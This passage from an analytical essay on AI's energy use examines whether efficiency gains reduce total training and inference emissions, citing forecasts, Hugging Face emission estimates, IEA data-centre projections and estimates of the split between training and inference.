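*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* applies the argument to models that write out long chains of reasoning. It predicts that even if hardware became a further 10 times more efficient and software a further 1,000 times, developers would use the gains for deeper reasoning and wider use. Olmo 3 provides some support for this. After the shared training stages, training the larger Think model used about 17 times as much energy as training the version that answers directly. Developers can always make a model reason for longer, so demand has no obvious limit other than cost.

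### The forecast that training's footprint would shrink

Patterson and colleagues argued the opposite in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022). They predicted that total training emissions would fall if the whole field adopted four practices: choosing efficient network designs, using chips built for machine learning, training in efficient cloud data centres and picking locations with clean electricity. They argued that together these could cut the energy of a training run by a factor of up to 100 and its emissions by a factor of up to 1,000. They also reported that machine learning had stayed below 15% of Google's energy use for three years.

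The Google evidence is weaker than it looks. Machine learning's share of the company's energy use was steady, but the total was growing, so machine learning used more energy each year. Some of the efficiency gains also cannot be repeated. Google's data centres now have an average PUE of 1.09, so eliminating all remaining overhead, such as cooling, would save only another 8%.

Training emissions have risen since the forecast, at least for open models. *Hugging Carbon* estimates that training the popular models on Hugging Face emitted about 450 tonnes in 2020–2021 and more than 40,000 tonnes in 2024–2025, roughly a 90-fold rise. The estimate probably overstates the growth, because people tend to download recent models and developers now publish more of their work on the site, but these biases are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

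Efficiency improved over this period, but computation grew far more. *Hugging Carbon* found that models trained on NVIDIA's H100 family had 56% lower emissions than models trained on the A100 family, for the same computation and electricity grid, which is a gain of about 2.3 times. Emissions from training Google's models still rose. Training T5, a 2019 language model, emitted 47 tonnes, while Luccioni and colleagues cite 1,248 tonnes for the Gemma family of open models.

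Patterson and colleagues made their forecast conditional on every developer adopting the practices, so the rise does not strictly refute it. But Google had adopted them, and its emissions per model release also rose. A company can report a fall in training emissions just by buying enough renewable power. Meta's market-based figure for its Llama models is effectively zero, while the location-based figure is 11,390 tonnes. (*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* attributes the 11,390 tonnes to Llama 3.3, but that is exactly the sum of the figures for the three sizes of Llama 3.1.) Market-based figures can't be used to test the forecast, because with enough renewable purchases they would be zero for a run of any size.

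### Cheaper answers and larger totals

Efficiency has improved even more in using AI than in training it. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) quotes Google's statement that the energy used by the median text prompt in its Gemini apps fell 33-fold in one year. The total energy used by those prompts would therefore have fallen unless people sent more than 33 times as many, or sent more demanding ones.

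The median energy per prompt can be low even when a few demanding prompts use most of the energy. If 99 prompts use 0.2 Wh each and one long reasoning task uses 100 Wh, the median is 0.2 Wh but the mean is 1.2 Wh, and the one task accounts for 83% of the energy. Google has said that its growing use of AI may make it harder to reduce emissions.

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The estimate measures cost rather than energy, but lower costs drive a rebound in use. People would have to do 13 times as many tasks of a given difficulty each year to keep total spending on them level. Users also move to newer models that can do harder tasks, which the estimate doesn't capture.

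Data centres as a whole used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). The International Energy Agency projects that this will double to 1,000 TWh by 2030, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). That is about 16% growth a year. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, or nearly 390 TWh.

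Critics of efficiency point out that these totals are rising despite large efficiency gains. Proponents can reply that the same amount of AI use would need many times more electricity at the efficiency of a few years ago. But most of that use would not have happened at the old cost, so efficiency has avoided less electricity than this comparison suggests. Demand for AI has also grown for reasons other than price, mainly because the models became more capable. To separate the effect of lower cost from that of better models, researchers would need to know how much AI people would have used if the models had improved but the cost had not fallen, and nobody has that figure.

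Under an absolute limit on energy or emissions, efficiency gains would allow more computing without pushing the total above the limit. The EU's rules for AI models require documentation but set no such limit.

### Training and inference

The effect of a better training method on total energy use also depends on how much of AI's energy goes into training. *Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories* (2026) compares three estimates of the ratio of development energy (all experiments and final runs) to the energy used to serve users. Converted to shares, they are:

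| Estimate | Development | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| Patterson and colleagues, from Google's energy use (2022) | 40% | 60% |
| Sustainable AI Group (2026) | 60% | 40% |
| Epoch AI, from OpenAI's spending in 2024 | 71% | 29% |

Only the Google figure is an energy split a company calculated from its own data, and it is several years old. The OpenAI figure is based on the assumption that energy use is proportional to spending, and 2024 was a year of heavy investment in research. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that inference may take more than 90% of a language model's computing, which is even further from the OpenAI figure. Those estimates may describe one widely used model over its lifetime, while a company's yearly total includes the development of models it has not yet released.

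The boundary between training and use is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, most of the energy goes to generating text, the same work as answering users, but developers count it as training. Bahi and colleagues estimate that after a model's release, AI agents that call it repeatedly can use ten to more than a hundred times as much energy per task as a single answer.

A new loss function that cut the energy used in all development by 20%, without leading anyone to train more, would reduce AI's total energy use by 14% if development accounted for 71% of it, by 8% if it accounted for 40%, and by 2% if it accounted for 10%. A rebound in training would make each of these savings smaller.
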